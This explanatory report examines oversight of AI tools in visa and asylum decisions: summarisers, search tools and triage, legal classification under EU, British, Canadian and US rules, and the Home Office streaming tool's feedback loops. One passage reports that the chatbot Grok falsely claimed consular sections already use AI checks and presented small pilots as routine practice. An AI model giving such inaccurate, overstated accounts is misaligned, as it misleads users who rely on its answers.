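# Oversight of language models used in visa, immigration and asylum decisions

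## How visa and asylum decisions are made, and where language models are used

Immigration authorities decide who may visit a country, who may settle in it, and who may stay because returning home would be dangerous. The *officer* who makes each decision may be a consular officer at an embassy, a visa officer in a processing centre, or a caseworker in an asylum office. The *applicant* is the person seeking a visa, permit or protection, including an asylum claimant. Since the late 2010s, some authorities have used software to sort applications. More recently, a few have given their staff *language models*, which are systems trained on text that generate new text, such as summaries, answers or draft letters. Britain's interior ministry, the Home Office, now uses two such models on asylum claims.

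Oversight of these tools covers what the officer must check, what a refusal letter must explain, how the applicant can contest the outcome and who examines the tool's results afterwards. The importance of each depends on the stage of the case at which the tool is used.

### A visitor visa

Ian Hopper, who retired from the US Foreign Service in 2025 after mostly consular postings, gives an ordinary example of a visa application in *The Foreign Service Journal*. A 25-year-old from Chennai with an entry-level job wants to attend a trade show in Las Vegas and completes a long form. The State Department's Bureau of Consular Affairs then pulls security and law-enforcement records and the applicant's travel history.

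An officer then interviews the applicant, usually in person. After the interview, the officer may issue or refuse the visa, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Visa Issuances, Refusals, and Revocations* (2026), a legal survey for the US Congress. Grounds for refusal include failing to show a plan to leave when the visa runs out, past misrepresentation, and being likely to need public support.

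An applicant whom the officer finds inadmissible receives notice of the reason, with a citation to the statute. In law, *reasons* are the explanation an authority must give for refusing an application, and a citation alone explains little. The applicant can generally apply again, but challenging the refusal in court is harder because, under the doctrine of consular nonreviewability, federal judges generally do not hear challenges to an officer's final decision. When the officer needs more information, the online portal shows the application as refused even though the case is still open.

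Britain and Canada *triage* applications, sorting them by expected risk or complexity before an officer assesses them. The Home Office's staff manual, *Complexity Application Routing Solution Visits* (2023), makes triage compulsory for British visit visas. The manual also includes a later stage of quality checks, which the department calls "decision assurance".

### An asylum claim

To qualify for asylum, a claimant must have suffered persecution, or fear it, because of race, religion, nationality, political opinion or membership of a particular social group. This test appears in the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) *Privacy Impact Assessment* for the American asylum division. Britain applies the same five grounds, which come from the Refugee Convention.

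In Britain, the claimant registers the claim and answers short screening questions about identity and route. A much longer interview follows, often through an interpreter. Its transcript becomes the main part of the *source record*, the original material in a case (forms, documents, interview transcript and country reports). The officer reads the transcript against the Home Office's country policy notes, which describe conditions in the place the claimant fled, and decides whether the account is credible and the danger real. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) reports that analysing transcripts and finding country information take up a substantial part of officers' time.

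A claimant who is refused can generally *appeal* to a tribunal or court, which can reconsider the facts and the outcome. *Judicial review* is narrower, because the court examines whether the decision was lawful and usually sends an unlawful one back instead of remaking it. Visitors whom Britain or Canada refuses can generally seek judicial review but not appeal.

| Stage | Visitor visa | Asylum claim | What a tool can do |
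|---|---|---|---|
| Submission | Form and documents | Registration, screening questions | |
| Document checks | Security records, travel history | Identity papers, supporting evidence | |
| Triage | Routing by risk or complexity | Allocation to a team or officer | **Sort** |
| Interview | Short, where there is one | Long, often through an interpreter | **Summarise** |
| Assessment | Eligibility, intention to leave | Credibility, danger on return | **Search** |
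| Decision note and letter | Visa, or refusal notice | Grant, or refusal letter with reasons | **Draft** |
| Quality check | Supervisor or sample review | Supervisor or sample review | **Check finished decisions** |
| Challenge | New application, limited court review | Appeal to a tribunal | |

Sorting can be done with fixed rules or a statistical model of past decisions, so it doesn't need a language model. Summarising tools shorten the transcript or the file. Search tools answer an officer's question from country reports or internal guidance. Drafting tools write the decision note or the letter, but a fluent paragraph may not be a *faithful explanation*, which states what actually produced the model's output rather than just giving a plausible account. Checking tools look for missing reasons or inconsistencies in an officer's finished decisions. An *audit*, by contrast, is a planned check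 of a tool's own outputs and effects in use, by people who did not produce them.

### Why people and machines both get these cases wrong

The United States issued 7.3 million visas in the 2022 fiscal year, excluding refusals, according to 18F, a former technology team in the US government. An American visitor-visa interview commonly lasts a few minutes. Hopper describes an "already-strained officer" who must also keep up with a stream of new policy announcements. The evidence arrives in many languages, and an interpreter's mistake in an asylum interview can look like a contradiction in the claimant's story in the written record.

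The central judgments would be uncertain even if officers had unlimited time. No document settles whether the trade-show visitor will fly home, or whether a claimant's account of an arrest is true. Consular services run validation studies that compare past visas with what the travellers later did, but these describe groups and cannot settle one person's case. A statistical model that learns from past decisions also learns any bias in them.

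Language models have their own weaknesses in such judgments. Hopper cites a 2025 University of Chicago study in which GPT-4 decided war-crimes cases from transcripts. The model followed precedent but gave almost no weight to a defendant's character or explanations, even when instructed to consider sympathy. GPT-4 is an old model and a war-crimes appeal is very different from a visa interview, so the result is only a reason to test current tools for the same weakness.

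Pairing an officer with a model does not necessarily correct the faults of either. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, or to miss what it does not flag, and a heavy caseload makes this more likely. A review should meet the standard of *meaningful human involvement*, which means that the reviewer has the information, time and authority to reach a different result. An officer who sees only a summary lacks the necessary information.

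### How a language model writes a summary or a draft

A language model generates text one *token* at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. Software first splits the instruction and the transcript into tokens. The model uses all the tokens so far to calculate a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the summary is complete. The probabilities depend on the model's training, first on very large amounts of text and later on graded answers.

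This basic procedure does not compare finished sentences with the transcript. If many accounts of arrest go on to describe detention, the model may write a sentence about detention even when the claimant described none. An *omission* is a relevant fact in the source record that is missing from the model's output. Every summary leaves things out, and what the model keeps depends on its training and the wording of the instruction, which may not match the legal test. A summary may drop a date that seems minor but reconciles two versions of events. Search tools can also lose facts. They usually retrieve passages first and write an answer from those, so a passage that the retrieval step misses never reaches the answer.

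Omissions are harder to catch than inventions, because an officer can check a detention mentioned in the summary against the transcript but may not notice that a date is missing. These faults are common enough to matter. Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026) notes that the Home Office removed 9% of the machine-made summaries from its asylum pilot because they were flawed.

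When Hopper asked the chatbot Grok about consular work, its answer falsely described consular sections as already using AI to check application data against every public record during the interview. When he asked for evidence, the reply presented future plans and small pilots as routine practice. A figure of 90% accuracy in predicting visa decisions came from one man's self-published article.

### Who uses what

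People writing about this subject also confuse plans with practice. EB-5 Insights' *The US Government's Expanding Use of AI in Immigration Adjudications* (2025), a law-firm article, lists StateChat among the systems "reshaping" how agencies review petitions and assess credibility. StateChat is the State Department's general chatbot for staff. *How the State Department Is Putting Generative AI to Work*, published by the Technology Modernization Fund, the federal fund that helped pay for StateChat, describes its use for writing and research, much of it for diplomatic cables. StateChat does use a language model, and Nextgov/FCW reported that it moved from Anthropic's Claude to OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Its closest known link to visas is a search function for the Foreign Affairs Manual, which ExecutiveGov reported in July 2026. Consular officers work from that manual, so an officer could use StateChat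 to look up a visa rule, which is very different from using it to assess an applicant's credibility.

The official inventories give the law firm's account little support. A copy of the State Department's *AI Inventory* (2024) from 28 December of that year lists 28 uses. None concerns visas, and examples include procurement bots and satellite monitoring of war damage. The list was probably already out of date, since GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, counted 51 uses at the department for 2024, 18 of them generative. The government-wide *2024 Federal AI Use Case Inventory* (2025) also lists 51 for the department and classes none as affecting rights or safety, which would be hard to reconcile with a tool that shaped visa decisions.

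Inside the United States, Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), part of Homeland Security, handles residence petitions and many asylum claims. Immigration Impact counted 18 USCIS uses of AI in Homeland Security's 2024 inventory. One, reported by FedScoop, is an evidence classifier that tags unlabelled pages in an application. Another compares the written narratives in humanitarian applications to find repeated wording, a possible sign of fraud. Alma's *What Employers Should Know About USCIS's Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a company blog post, describes this second tool and finds no public evidence that AI writes the agency's decisions or letters.

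The reliability of an AI inventory depends on how the agency labels its own tools. FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) reports that the Department of Homeland Security's January 2026 inventory lists more than 200 active uses. Officials had exempted 46 of them from stricter rules that would otherwise have applied, mostly reasoning that the tool only supported a decision.

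The US government plans to use more AI in visa and immigration work. In June 2026 the Homeland Security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, told lawmakers that a first AI platform would open within 30 days, according to IANS's *US plans AI push for visa processing* (2026). It would start with the backlog in the programme for people who came to the country as children, but he did not specify what kind of AI it would use. In FedScoop's *State Department is gearing up to ‘roll out agentic AI’*, the department's technology chief spoke of modernising visa systems and placing AI agents, which act with little supervision, on top of older software. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Reported State Department plans to use AI to revoke visas of students* (2025) records a press report about using AI to review students' social media. That programme concerns visas already in force, so it falls outside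 both timelines above.

Open Rights Group's *AI in Asylum Decisions* says that both British asylum tools use GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. In an answer published in Parallel Parliament's *Visas* (2024), a British minister said that the routing system for visit visas does not use AI. Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* reports that the department's sorting tools have assessed more than 7 million applications, while its staff are still experimenting with generative AI.

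| Authority | Tool and task | Date | Language model? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, visas | Complexity Application Routing Solution: sorts visit-visa applications | Present form since April 2023 | No | Home Office; Parallel Parliament |
| Britain, asylum | Asylum Policy Search: searches country information | Full use since July 2025 | Yes | Open Rights Group |
| Britain, asylum | Asylum Case Summarisation: summarises interviews | Full use since April 2026 | Yes | Open Rights Group |
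| Canada, visas and residence | Sorts applications; picks out simple, low-risk ones | Since 2018 | No | Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada |
| US State Department | StateChat: general staff chatbot, with search of the manual | Since late 2024 | Yes | FedScoop; ExecutiveGov |
| US, USCIS | Evidence classifier: tags pages | In use by early 2024 | No | FedScoop |

The British, Canadian and American governments all describe these tools as assistance. A British minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum* (2026) calls the summary tool "an aid to case working" that cannot decide a claim. The Canadian strategy goes further, listing both triage and summaries as low-risk administrative tasks outside the decision-making process. American policy reserves its strictest rules for tools whose output is a "principal basis" for a decision. These descriptions may be accurate, but they can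 overlook how a summary affects a case. If the officer reads the summary instead of the transcript, an omission can change the decision as much as a recommendation would.

### What each kind of error costs

If the Chennai applicant is wrongly refused, they miss a trade show, lose the application fee and may have more trouble with the next application that asks about earlier refusals. An asylum claimant who is wrongly refused may be returned to persecution, which no later correction can undo. Appeals are meant to catch such errors, but they work only if the claimant can tell from the reasons given for the refusal what went wrong.

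Wrong grants are harder to detect than wrong refusals because people who are given a visa don't appeal. The traveller may overstay or, much more rarely, do serious harm. Hopper calls every visa decision a national security decision. In asylum, a wrong grant gives protection to someone who does not qualify for it. An authority that learns about its tool's errors only from complaints will hear about wrong refusals but almost never about wrong grants, so it has to look for wrong grants itself.

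Delay harms even people whose cases the officer would have decided correctly. British asylum appeals took nearly 50 weeks on average in April 2025, according to EIN's *Home Office to expand AI use in asylum decision-making*, and many claimants spend that time in state accommodation. In the United States, some visa applicants sue just to get a decision. The serious argument for the tools is that if a summary saves an officer an hour without loss of accuracy, another case can be decided sooner. Each check that an oversight rule adds reduces that saving, and a rule that suits a page-tagging tool may be far too weak for one that drafts refusals. Which duties to give reasons, allow challenges and carry out audits should apply to each of the five tasks?

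## Working out which legal rules a tool falls under

The European Union, Britain, Canada and the United States all impose duties based on a tool's legal class, but they define the classes differently. For example, a summariser that needs an impact assessment in Canada may need only an inventory entry in the United States. Answering four questions in order is enough to classify most tools.

1. Does the tool decide the application, recommend an outcome, or shape what the officer sees? The answer should come from what is on the officer's screen at the moment of decision, because a product description can call almost anything an aid. Sorting, summarising and searching all shape what the officer sees.
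2. Does it profile people? Profiling means processing personal data automatically to evaluate something about a person, such as reliability or likely behaviour. A score for the risk of overstaying profiles the applicant, and a plain transcript does not.
3. Can the officer realistically depart from the output? A log of how often officers do so is better evidence than a policy saying that they may.
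4. Which country's law applies? It generally follows the authority that decides, wherever the applicant lives. A French consulate in Chennai works under EU law, and so does a contractor that handles part of the examination for it. Britain's Home Office is outside the EU's AI Act when it decides British claims.

The first three answers are facts about the tool and the office, so they are the same in every jurisdiction, but their legal weight varies a great deal. For example, the answer to the third question has almost no effect on how the AI Act classifies a tool, but it is decisive under British data protection law.

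### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) applies its heaviest duties to "high-risk" systems, and Annex III lists the uses that qualify. Point 7 deals with migration, asylum and border control. Paragraph (b) covers tools that assess the risk a traveller poses. Paragraph (c) covers tools that help authorities examine applications for asylum, visas or residence permits, including by assessing the reliability of evidence.

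The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) interpret "assistance" broadly, to include early steps such as analysing an interview or country information if they matter to the decision. A high-risk system remains high-risk even if an officer makes the final decision, because human involvement cannot change what the system is for. The EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems and does not exempt a system for having it.

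The guidelines are a draft and are not binding. According to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026), the consultation ran until 23 July 2026 and the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year. National regulators will probably rely on the text anyway.

Article 6(3) of the Act lets the *provider* exempt a listed tool if the tool performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of finished human work, detects patterns in past decisions, or does preparatory work for an assessment. The provider is the body that develops a tool, or has it developed, and puts it into service under its own name. An authority that commissions its own summariser is both the provider and the *deployer*, the Act's word for the user, so it decides whether its own tool is exempt.

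The Commission wants a narrow reading of all four conditions, because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights. Its examples can be matched to the five tasks that tools perform in visa and asylum work:

| Task | Probably exempt | Probably high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Sort | Checks that a form is complete; files documents under fixed labels | Ranks applicants by predicted risk of overstaying |
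| Summarise | Writes a neutral summary, transcript or translation | Adds facts, judges credibility or links statements to the legal test |
| Search | Points to relevant legal provisions and internal guidance | Uses country information to support or challenge a person's evidence |
| Draft | Corrects grammar in a finished decision | Formulates legal or factual grounds that the officer did not state |
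| Check finished decisions | Looks for patterns in closed files, for quality reports | Proposes outcomes in live cases |

A tool that profiles people never qualifies for the exemption, however small its task. This excludes nearly every system that assigns a risk score or flag to a named traveller. A tool that gives a credibility signal about an asylum claimant would probably be excluded too, since the legal definition of profiling includes a person's reliability.

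A tool can be high-risk even if none of its parts is high-risk alone. The Commission gives the example of one module that calculates overstay rates by route and season, and a second, containing no AI, that applies those rates to named travellers as fixed rules. Canada's immigration department built some of its sorting in a similar way, using models of past decisions to design "if-then" rules. A European authority copying that design should not assume that the rules engine is exempt.

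### Whether an interview summary is only preparatory

Under the draft guidelines, tools that produce neutral interview summaries are exempt, like those that produce transcripts and translations, as long as they neither advise on next steps nor suggest an outcome. The European Commission repeats the example on its public help site for the Act. A provider seeking an exemption for a summariser can therefore cite this example directly.

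Treating a tool that summarises claimants' interviews as preparatory fits poorly with the rest of the Commission's draft. A preparatory tool is supposed to supply only general input to the officer's assessment. The Commission gives the example of a tool that supplies references to the relevant law and guidance. It accepts this tool as preparatory because the tool does not analyse the case at hand, whereas an interview summary is entirely about that case.

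The Commission's draft exempts a tool that organises a case file only if the tool does not rank the materials or leave any out. A summariser leaves material out by design, and the draft does not explain why this should disqualify a filing tool but not a summariser. The draft also says that the decisive factor is a task's role in the process and its closeness to the final decision, and summarising is very close to that decision when an officer bases it on the summary.

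The conditions on neutrality are strict, and a provider could break them without noticing. A tool loses the exemption if it links an applicant's statements to the legal framework. A busy officer would find a summary most useful if it were arranged under the five grounds of the Refugee Convention, but a tool that arranges it that way may well be high-risk.

A tool also loses the exemption if it adds anything the applicant did not say. How this applies to language models is unclear, because they can invent details. Classification depends on a tool's intended purpose, so a provider could argue that an invented detail is a malfunction and does not change the tool's class. The opposing argument is that such errors are foreseeable. The Home Office's 9% figure for flawed summaries does not separate invented details from other mistakes.

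A stand-alone summariser that writes only neutral prose is probably exempt under the draft as written. It is probably not exempt if it is built into an assistant that also searches country information and drafts the refusal, because the Commission assesses an integrated assistant as a whole.

### What the class requires, and from when

An authority that deploys a high-risk system must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system in use and keep its logs for at least six months. Under Article 26 it must also assign oversight to people with the training and authority to do it, and tell applicants that it is using the system. Article 27 requires public bodies to assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it. The provider has more duties, including risk management, technical documentation and accuracy testing.

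If the provider claims the exemption, those duties no longer apply, and the applicant loses the right to an explanation under Article 86. The provider must still document why the exemption applies and why the tool does not profile anyone. It must also register the tool in an EU database, where migration systems are listed in a section closed to the public. Regulators can demand the documentation, reclassify the tool and fine a provider who misclassified it to avoid the rules.

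None of the high-risk duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved their start for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Legislators postponed the duties because technical standards and national regulators were late, which would have made compliance much more expensive.

The Act applies to tools already in use by December 2027 only if their design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. An authority that introduces a high-risk summariser in November 2027 could therefore use it for more than two and a half years before the duties apply. Replacing the underlying language model in that time might count as a significant change, but the regulation does not settle this. AI components of the EU's shared databases,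 such as the Visa Information System, have a separate timetable that runs to the end of 2030.

Authorities already have a duty to take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, whether the tools they use are exempt or high-risk. The 2026 regulation weakened this duty, which no longer requires employers to ensure any particular level of knowledge.

### Automated decisions under the GDPR

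The GDPR, the EU's general data protection law, already applies to these tools, whatever their class under the AI Act. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that rests solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. A visa refusal has such effects. EU or national law may authorise automated decisions, but only with safeguards for the person concerned.

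Read literally, Article 22 would not cover a refusal signed by an officer. The EU's Court of Justice closed part of that gap in December 2023 with its *SCHUFA* judgment (C-634/21). A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculated how likely people were to repay their debts. The agency argued that the lender had made the decision. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

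The court reasoned that treating the score as merely a preparatory act would leave a gap in protection. The agency that understood the score would have no duties to people under Article 22, and the lender that had to answer them would not know how the score arose. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led to refusal.

The case concerned a private loan, but Article 22 also applies to public bodies. A visa authority whose officers almost always follow a risk score should expect the same analysis, and its figures on how often officers disagree with the score would be central evidence.

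*SCHUFA* is much less useful for challenging a summary. The case concerned a number that evaluated a person and pointed towards a result. A neutral summary gives the officer no such result to follow, even if its omissions steer the officer towards refusal. A lawyer could argue for extending the judgment, since the court interpreted "decision" broadly, but nothing in the ruling requires it.

The GDPR's wording may also change. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a separate law on data that would redraft Article 22, so anyone writing rules should check the current text.

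### Britain's test of meaningful human involvement

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Britain's version of Article 22 from 5 February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision.

When a significant decision is solely automated, the authority must give the person information about it and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Most asylum files contain sensitive data, such as religion, ethnicity and political opinion. An authority may not take a solely automated decision based on such data without explicit consent, unless a narrow exception applies, such as a law authorising the decision for reasons of substantial public interest.

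The Act does not define "meaningful". Ministers can make regulations on what counts, so the standard could become tighter or looser without a new Act of Parliament. Requiring information, time and authority is a sensible working standard, but the Act does not specify those elements.

This part of British law has no middle category like the EU's high-risk class. The special safeguards all apply unless an officer is meaningfully involved in the decision, in which case none of them do. An officer who interviews the claimant, reads the summary and writes the decision would very likely count as meaningfully involved. An officer who sees only the summary and has ten minutes to decide should not, but a claimant would have to prove how the officer worked.

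General law fills some of the remaining gaps. Open Rights Group's *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government*, a legal opinion that the campaign group commissioned, applies the Equality Act 2010, the Human Rights Act 1998, ordinary data protection duties and public law to the two Home Office asylum tools. Its strongest point is that officers must by law consider all the material facts of a claim, but both tools may leave some out because they write new text instead of just indexing the originals.

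The opinion also assesses the tools against the government's AI Playbook, which calls for meaningful human control at the right stage. The Playbook is guidance, so departing from it does not by itself make a decision unlawful. However, a court may take the Playbook into account when applying the general law.

### Canada's impact levels

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which the Treasury Board last amended in June 2025, binds most federal departments. It covers technology that either assists or replaces an official's judgment, so a tool is still covered when an official signs the decision. Before using a system, a department completes an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a scored questionnaire that places the system on one of four levels.

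| Level | Expected effect on people | Expert review | Final decision | Approval to operate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none; brief | Not required | May be automated | No special approval |
| II | Moderate; short-term and probably reversible | At least one source | May be automated | No special approval |
| III | High; lasting and hard to reverse | At least one source | Must be human | Head of the department |
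| IV | Very high; irreversible | At least two sources | Must be human | Treasury Board |

A department's safeguards can lower the impact level assigned to its tool. The questionnaire produces an impact score as a percentage, and level III starts just above 50%. A department that earns at least 80% of the available points for its safeguards may deduct 15% from its impact score. A tool that scores 55% can therefore drop to level II, where the Directive does not require a human to make the final decision.

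An interview summariser should fall under the Directive. The Treasury Board's guide to generative AI gives summarising a client's data as an example of a use that can affect an administrative decision, and to which the Directive therefore applies. This is the clearest official answer in any of the four systems on whether such a tool is covered.

By contrast, the February 2026 strategy of Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada itself puts triage and summaries in the lowest of three tiers of AI use, the "everyday" tier, along with producing documents. "Program" uses, such as spotting anomalies or recommending options to officers, carry medium risk. The third tier covers experimental uses, which the department has no plans to adopt.

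The department may not have had interview summaries in mind. It describes everyday tasks as simple, repetitive and predictable, and its worked examples are human resources and requests for government records. A visa interview about someone's work, family and plans is not predictable in that sense. The tiers also overlap on triage, because the department lists flagging straightforward files for a quick decision under medium risk. It calls the Directive central to its approach but does not match the strategy's tiers to the Directive's four levels. A manager who read only the strategy could conclude, probably wrongly, that a summariser needs no impact assessment.

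### The American "principal basis" test

In the United States, the main text is memorandum M-25-21, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. It defines AI as high-impact when its output is a "principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. A tool can still be high-impact if a person reviews its output. The memorandum also lists purposes that it presumes to be high-impact, but an agency can rebut the presumption in writing.

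Agencies must apply minimum practices to high-impact AI. They must test the tool and assess its impact before deployment, then monitor it in use, train its operators, and provide suitable human oversight. They must also offer affected people a way to seek human review or appeal, and take account of feedback from users and the public. Agencies had a year, until April 2026, to put these practices in place or stop using the tool.

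An agency's chief AI officer can waive any of the minimum practices for a particular use, but must find in writing that the practice would increase the overall risk to rights or safety, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The agency reports its waivers to the budget office and publishes a summary. Limited pilots can also run without the minimum practices under certain conditions.

A waiver therefore requires a reason and leaves a record. Deciding that a tool was never high-impact is easier, and the Department of Homeland Security did so for its 46 exempted uses. Applicants can do little about this classification, because the memorandum instructs agencies and gives individuals no right to sue.

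### The same summariser in all four systems

Suppose a tool summarizes a 40-page interview transcript in two neutral pages. It never scores the applicant or recommends an outcome, and the officer can open the full transcript. In one case, the summary omits a date that reconciles two accounts of an arrest. The officer reads the summary, sees a contradiction and refuses the claim.

| Legal system | Likely class | What would change it |
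|---|---|---|
| EU, AI Act | Listed in Annex III, but exempt as preparatory under the draft guidelines | Credibility signals, legal headings, or a link to a drafting tool |
| EU, GDPR | Outside Article 22 | A score or recommendation that officers follow strongly |
| Britain | Outside the safeguards for automated decisions | Proof that the officer's involvement was not meaningful |
| Canada | Within the Directive, at a level set by the assessment | Little, though the department might treat it as clerical |
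| United States | Probably not high-impact | A finding that officers decide mainly from the summary |

In Canada, a separate tribunal holds asylum hearings, so the Canadian row fits a visa or residence interview better than an asylum interview. Otherwise, the pattern is the same for both kinds of case.

Only Canada's rules clearly cover the tool, because they apply to tools that assist an officer's judgment. The GDPR and British tests cover cases where a human adopts a machine-made result with little thought. Here, the officer may have thought hard about the case and reasoned soundly but still been wrong, because the summary left out a date. The American test could cover the tool, since a summary might be a principal basis for the refusal, but the agency makes that judgment about its own tool.

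### The case for and against exempting summaries

Cost is the most practical argument for light regulation. Complying with all the high-risk rules means paying for documentation, testing and monitoring, and an authority with a large backlog may reasonably prefer to spend that money on officers. Clerks and officers have written case summaries for decades without impact assessments, and their summaries leave things out too. The European Commission also presents the short list of high-risk uses as a way to spare most AI systems an unnecessary burden.

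The exemption may also improve design. Providers that want to keep it have a reason to leave out credibility scores and suggested outcomes, the most dangerous features a summariser could have. They would lose that reason if every summariser were classified as high-risk.

However, a model that tends to drop dates can affect every file it processes, not just one clerk's cases. The provider also decides whether its own tool is exempt, and applicants may never learn that a tool was involved, so there are few ways for errors to be discovered. Open Rights Group's opinion reports its understanding that asylum claimants in Britain are not told.

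The evidence that the risk is low is also weak. According to the same opinion, the Home Office has not explained how it measured accuracy in the summary pilot. For the search tool, it appears to have relied on users' confidence, and 5% of users said they were not confident in its accuracy. The opinion is an advocate's document based only on published material, but the gap it identifies is real, because an authority cannot know that omissions are rare if it has not counted them.

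The cost argument is a good reason to keep duties proportionate, but it doesn't address whether a summary influences the decision. The clerical argument is convincing for transcripts and for filing under fixed labels, where the officer still sees everything. For summaries, it holds only if officers still read the transcript, and none of the four systems makes that a condition of lighter treatment. An authority could check by logging whether the officer opened the transcript before deciding.

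## Sorting applications before an officer reads them

Triage affects a case earlier than a summary does, by determining which officer receives the file, how long that officer can spend on it and which extra checks follow. The documented triage tools are British and Canadian and handle visa and residence applications, not asylum claims. None is a language model. They apply fixed rules, some of which analysts derived from statistical models of past decisions. They are still the best evidence on how sorting affects later decisions, because inspectors examined the British tools on site and published refusal rates and waiting times.

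### The British streaming tool

From 2015 the Home Office rated visa applications with software it called the streaming tool. The tool put each application through a decision tree, a series of yes/no questions, and rated it green, amber or red for low, medium or high risk. Nationality was one of the inputs. Treating people differently by nationality normally counts as race discrimination under the Equality Act 2010, but a minister can authorise immigration officials to do it, and the Home Office relied on such an authorisation.

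Bolt (2017), in *An inspection of entry clearance processing operations in Croydon and Istanbul*, examined the tool as Britain's chief inspector of borders and immigration. He found that the rating determined how many visit applications an officer should decide in a day. His figures for Croydon, with refusal rates from January and February 2017, were:

| Rating | Applications | Refused | Daily target per officer |
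|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 13,560 | 3.64% | 75 |
| Amber | 3,662 | 18.92% | 35 |
| Red | 6,421 | 51.41% | 25 |

In a seven-and-a-half-hour working day, these targets allow six minutes for a green file and 18 for a red one. At one point in late 2016, officers in Istanbul averaged 137 decisions a day, or just over three minutes each.

The refusal rate for red files was 14 times the rate for green ones. The tool may have identified risk accurately, or officers may have looked harder for problems in red files and read them less generously. Nearly half of the applicants rated red received visas, so officers did not simply follow the rating. But Bolt saw a risk that confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already expects, would make the tool a "de facto decision-making tool". When his inspectors disputed particular decisions, managers appeared to defend those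 decisions by citing the rating.

The office could not tell from its quality checks which explanation was right. Managers focused on decisions that went against the rating, which were refusals of green applications and grants of red ones. There were more than 3,600 of these in two months, and Croydon had five managers to review them. Grants of green applications, which made up most decisions, needed no routine review. Officers were also told not to keep copies of the supporting documents for these grants, so anyone who later reviewed a wrong one would have had little more than the officer's note.

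### The legal challenge

In early 2020 the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants (JCWI), a charity, and Foxglove, a digital rights group, brought a judicial review against the tool. They argued that it discriminated unlawfully by race and contained feedback loops that would lead to more discrimination. In a statement reported by DIGIT, JCWI described a circle in which biased enforcement and visa statistics kept the same countries on a list of suspect nationalities.

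The Home Office stopped using the tool in August 2020, before any court had ruled on it, so there is no precedent from the case on when nationality-based triage is unlawful. JCWI said the withdrawal effectively conceded the claim. The Home Secretary, Priti Patel, promised a redesign that would consider unconscious bias and the use of nationality, according to EPIC's *UK government agrees to stop using visa streaming algorithm*.

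It also left the claim about feedback untested. Managers had told Bolt they supplied the tool with data on known abuses, such as breaches of visa conditions after arrival. Breaches are better evidence of risk than refusals, because refusals are the visa officers' own decisions. But breaches can still mislead if enforcement teams look harder for them among some nationalities than others.

A minister said in an answer on Parallel Parliament that the streaming tool did not use AI. This does not rebut the charge that the tool created a feedback loop, because a loop does not require a system that learns. Staff can create one with a spreadsheet by updating a risk list each year from the previous year's refusals.

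### How a feedback loop confirms its own rating

Suppose two groups of 1,000 visa applicants are equally honest, and each includes 100 people who are ineligible. A triage tool sends group A to light review and group B to intensive review. Light review catches 40% of the ineligible applicants and wrongly refuses 1% of the eligible ones. Intensive review catches 90% of the ineligible applicants but wrongly refuses 10% of the eligible ones, because an officer who looks longer finds more minor discrepancies.

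| Per 1,000 applicants | Group A, light review | Group B, intensive review |
|---|---|---|
| Ineligible, refused | 40 | 90 |
| Eligible, wrongly refused | 9 | 90 |
| All refusals | 49 (4.9%) | 180 (18%) |
| Ineligible among those granted | 60 of 951 (6.3%) | 10 of 820 (1.2%) |

The recorded refusal rate is 4.9% for group A and 18% for group B, so the rating seems to have been right. If the authority uses these rates to update the tool, group B keeps its high-risk rating and the next year's figures will seem to confirm it again, even if nobody in the office is prejudiced.

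Half of the refusals in group B are mistakes, but the refusal statistics do not show this. Among people granted visas, the share who are ineligible is five times higher in group A. Their later behaviour would reflect this difference, but an authority would notice it only if it checked on travellers from both groups equally often.

### The routing tool that replaced it

The Home Office first replaced the streaming tool with four criteria that staff checked by hand, none of which mentioned nationality. They covered recent travel or residence in certain countries, the cost of the trip as a share of income, two years of employment for the applicant or a sponsor, and a stay of less than a month. Applicants who met three went to a junior officer, and everyone else went to a more senior one.

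Neal (2023), who succeeded Bolt as chief inspector, records in *An inspection of visit visa operations* that the Home Office brought back a list of nationalities whose applications officers could examine more rigorously in October 2021. The next month, it automated much of the sorting under the name Complexity Application Routing Solution. It has since introduced similar routing for student and family visas.

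The official register of algorithmic tools, *Find out how algorithmic tools are used in public organisations*, has carried an entry for the visit-visa version since December 2024. Its summary describes a "semi-automated workflow routing solution" that identifies likely complexity from what applicants declare. The staff manual, the Home Office's *Complexity application routing solution (visits) (CARS(V))* (2023), sets out the procedure:

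1. The software compares the application with risk profiles, which are combinations of characteristics that the Home Office has linked to immigration abuse, and with contact details from earlier frauds. A match makes the application "complex".
2. If nothing matches, a single strong indicator can settle the route. A record of compliant travel points to "non-complex", and a declared criminal offence points to "complex".
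3. The software then counts nine weaker attributes, all favourable. An applicant with at least three, including one that officials can verify objectively, is non-complex. All remaining applications are complex.

Junior officers receive only non-complex files. They may grant a visa but not refuse one, so they must pass any doubtful file to a senior officer. The manual forbids officers from basing their assessment on the route.

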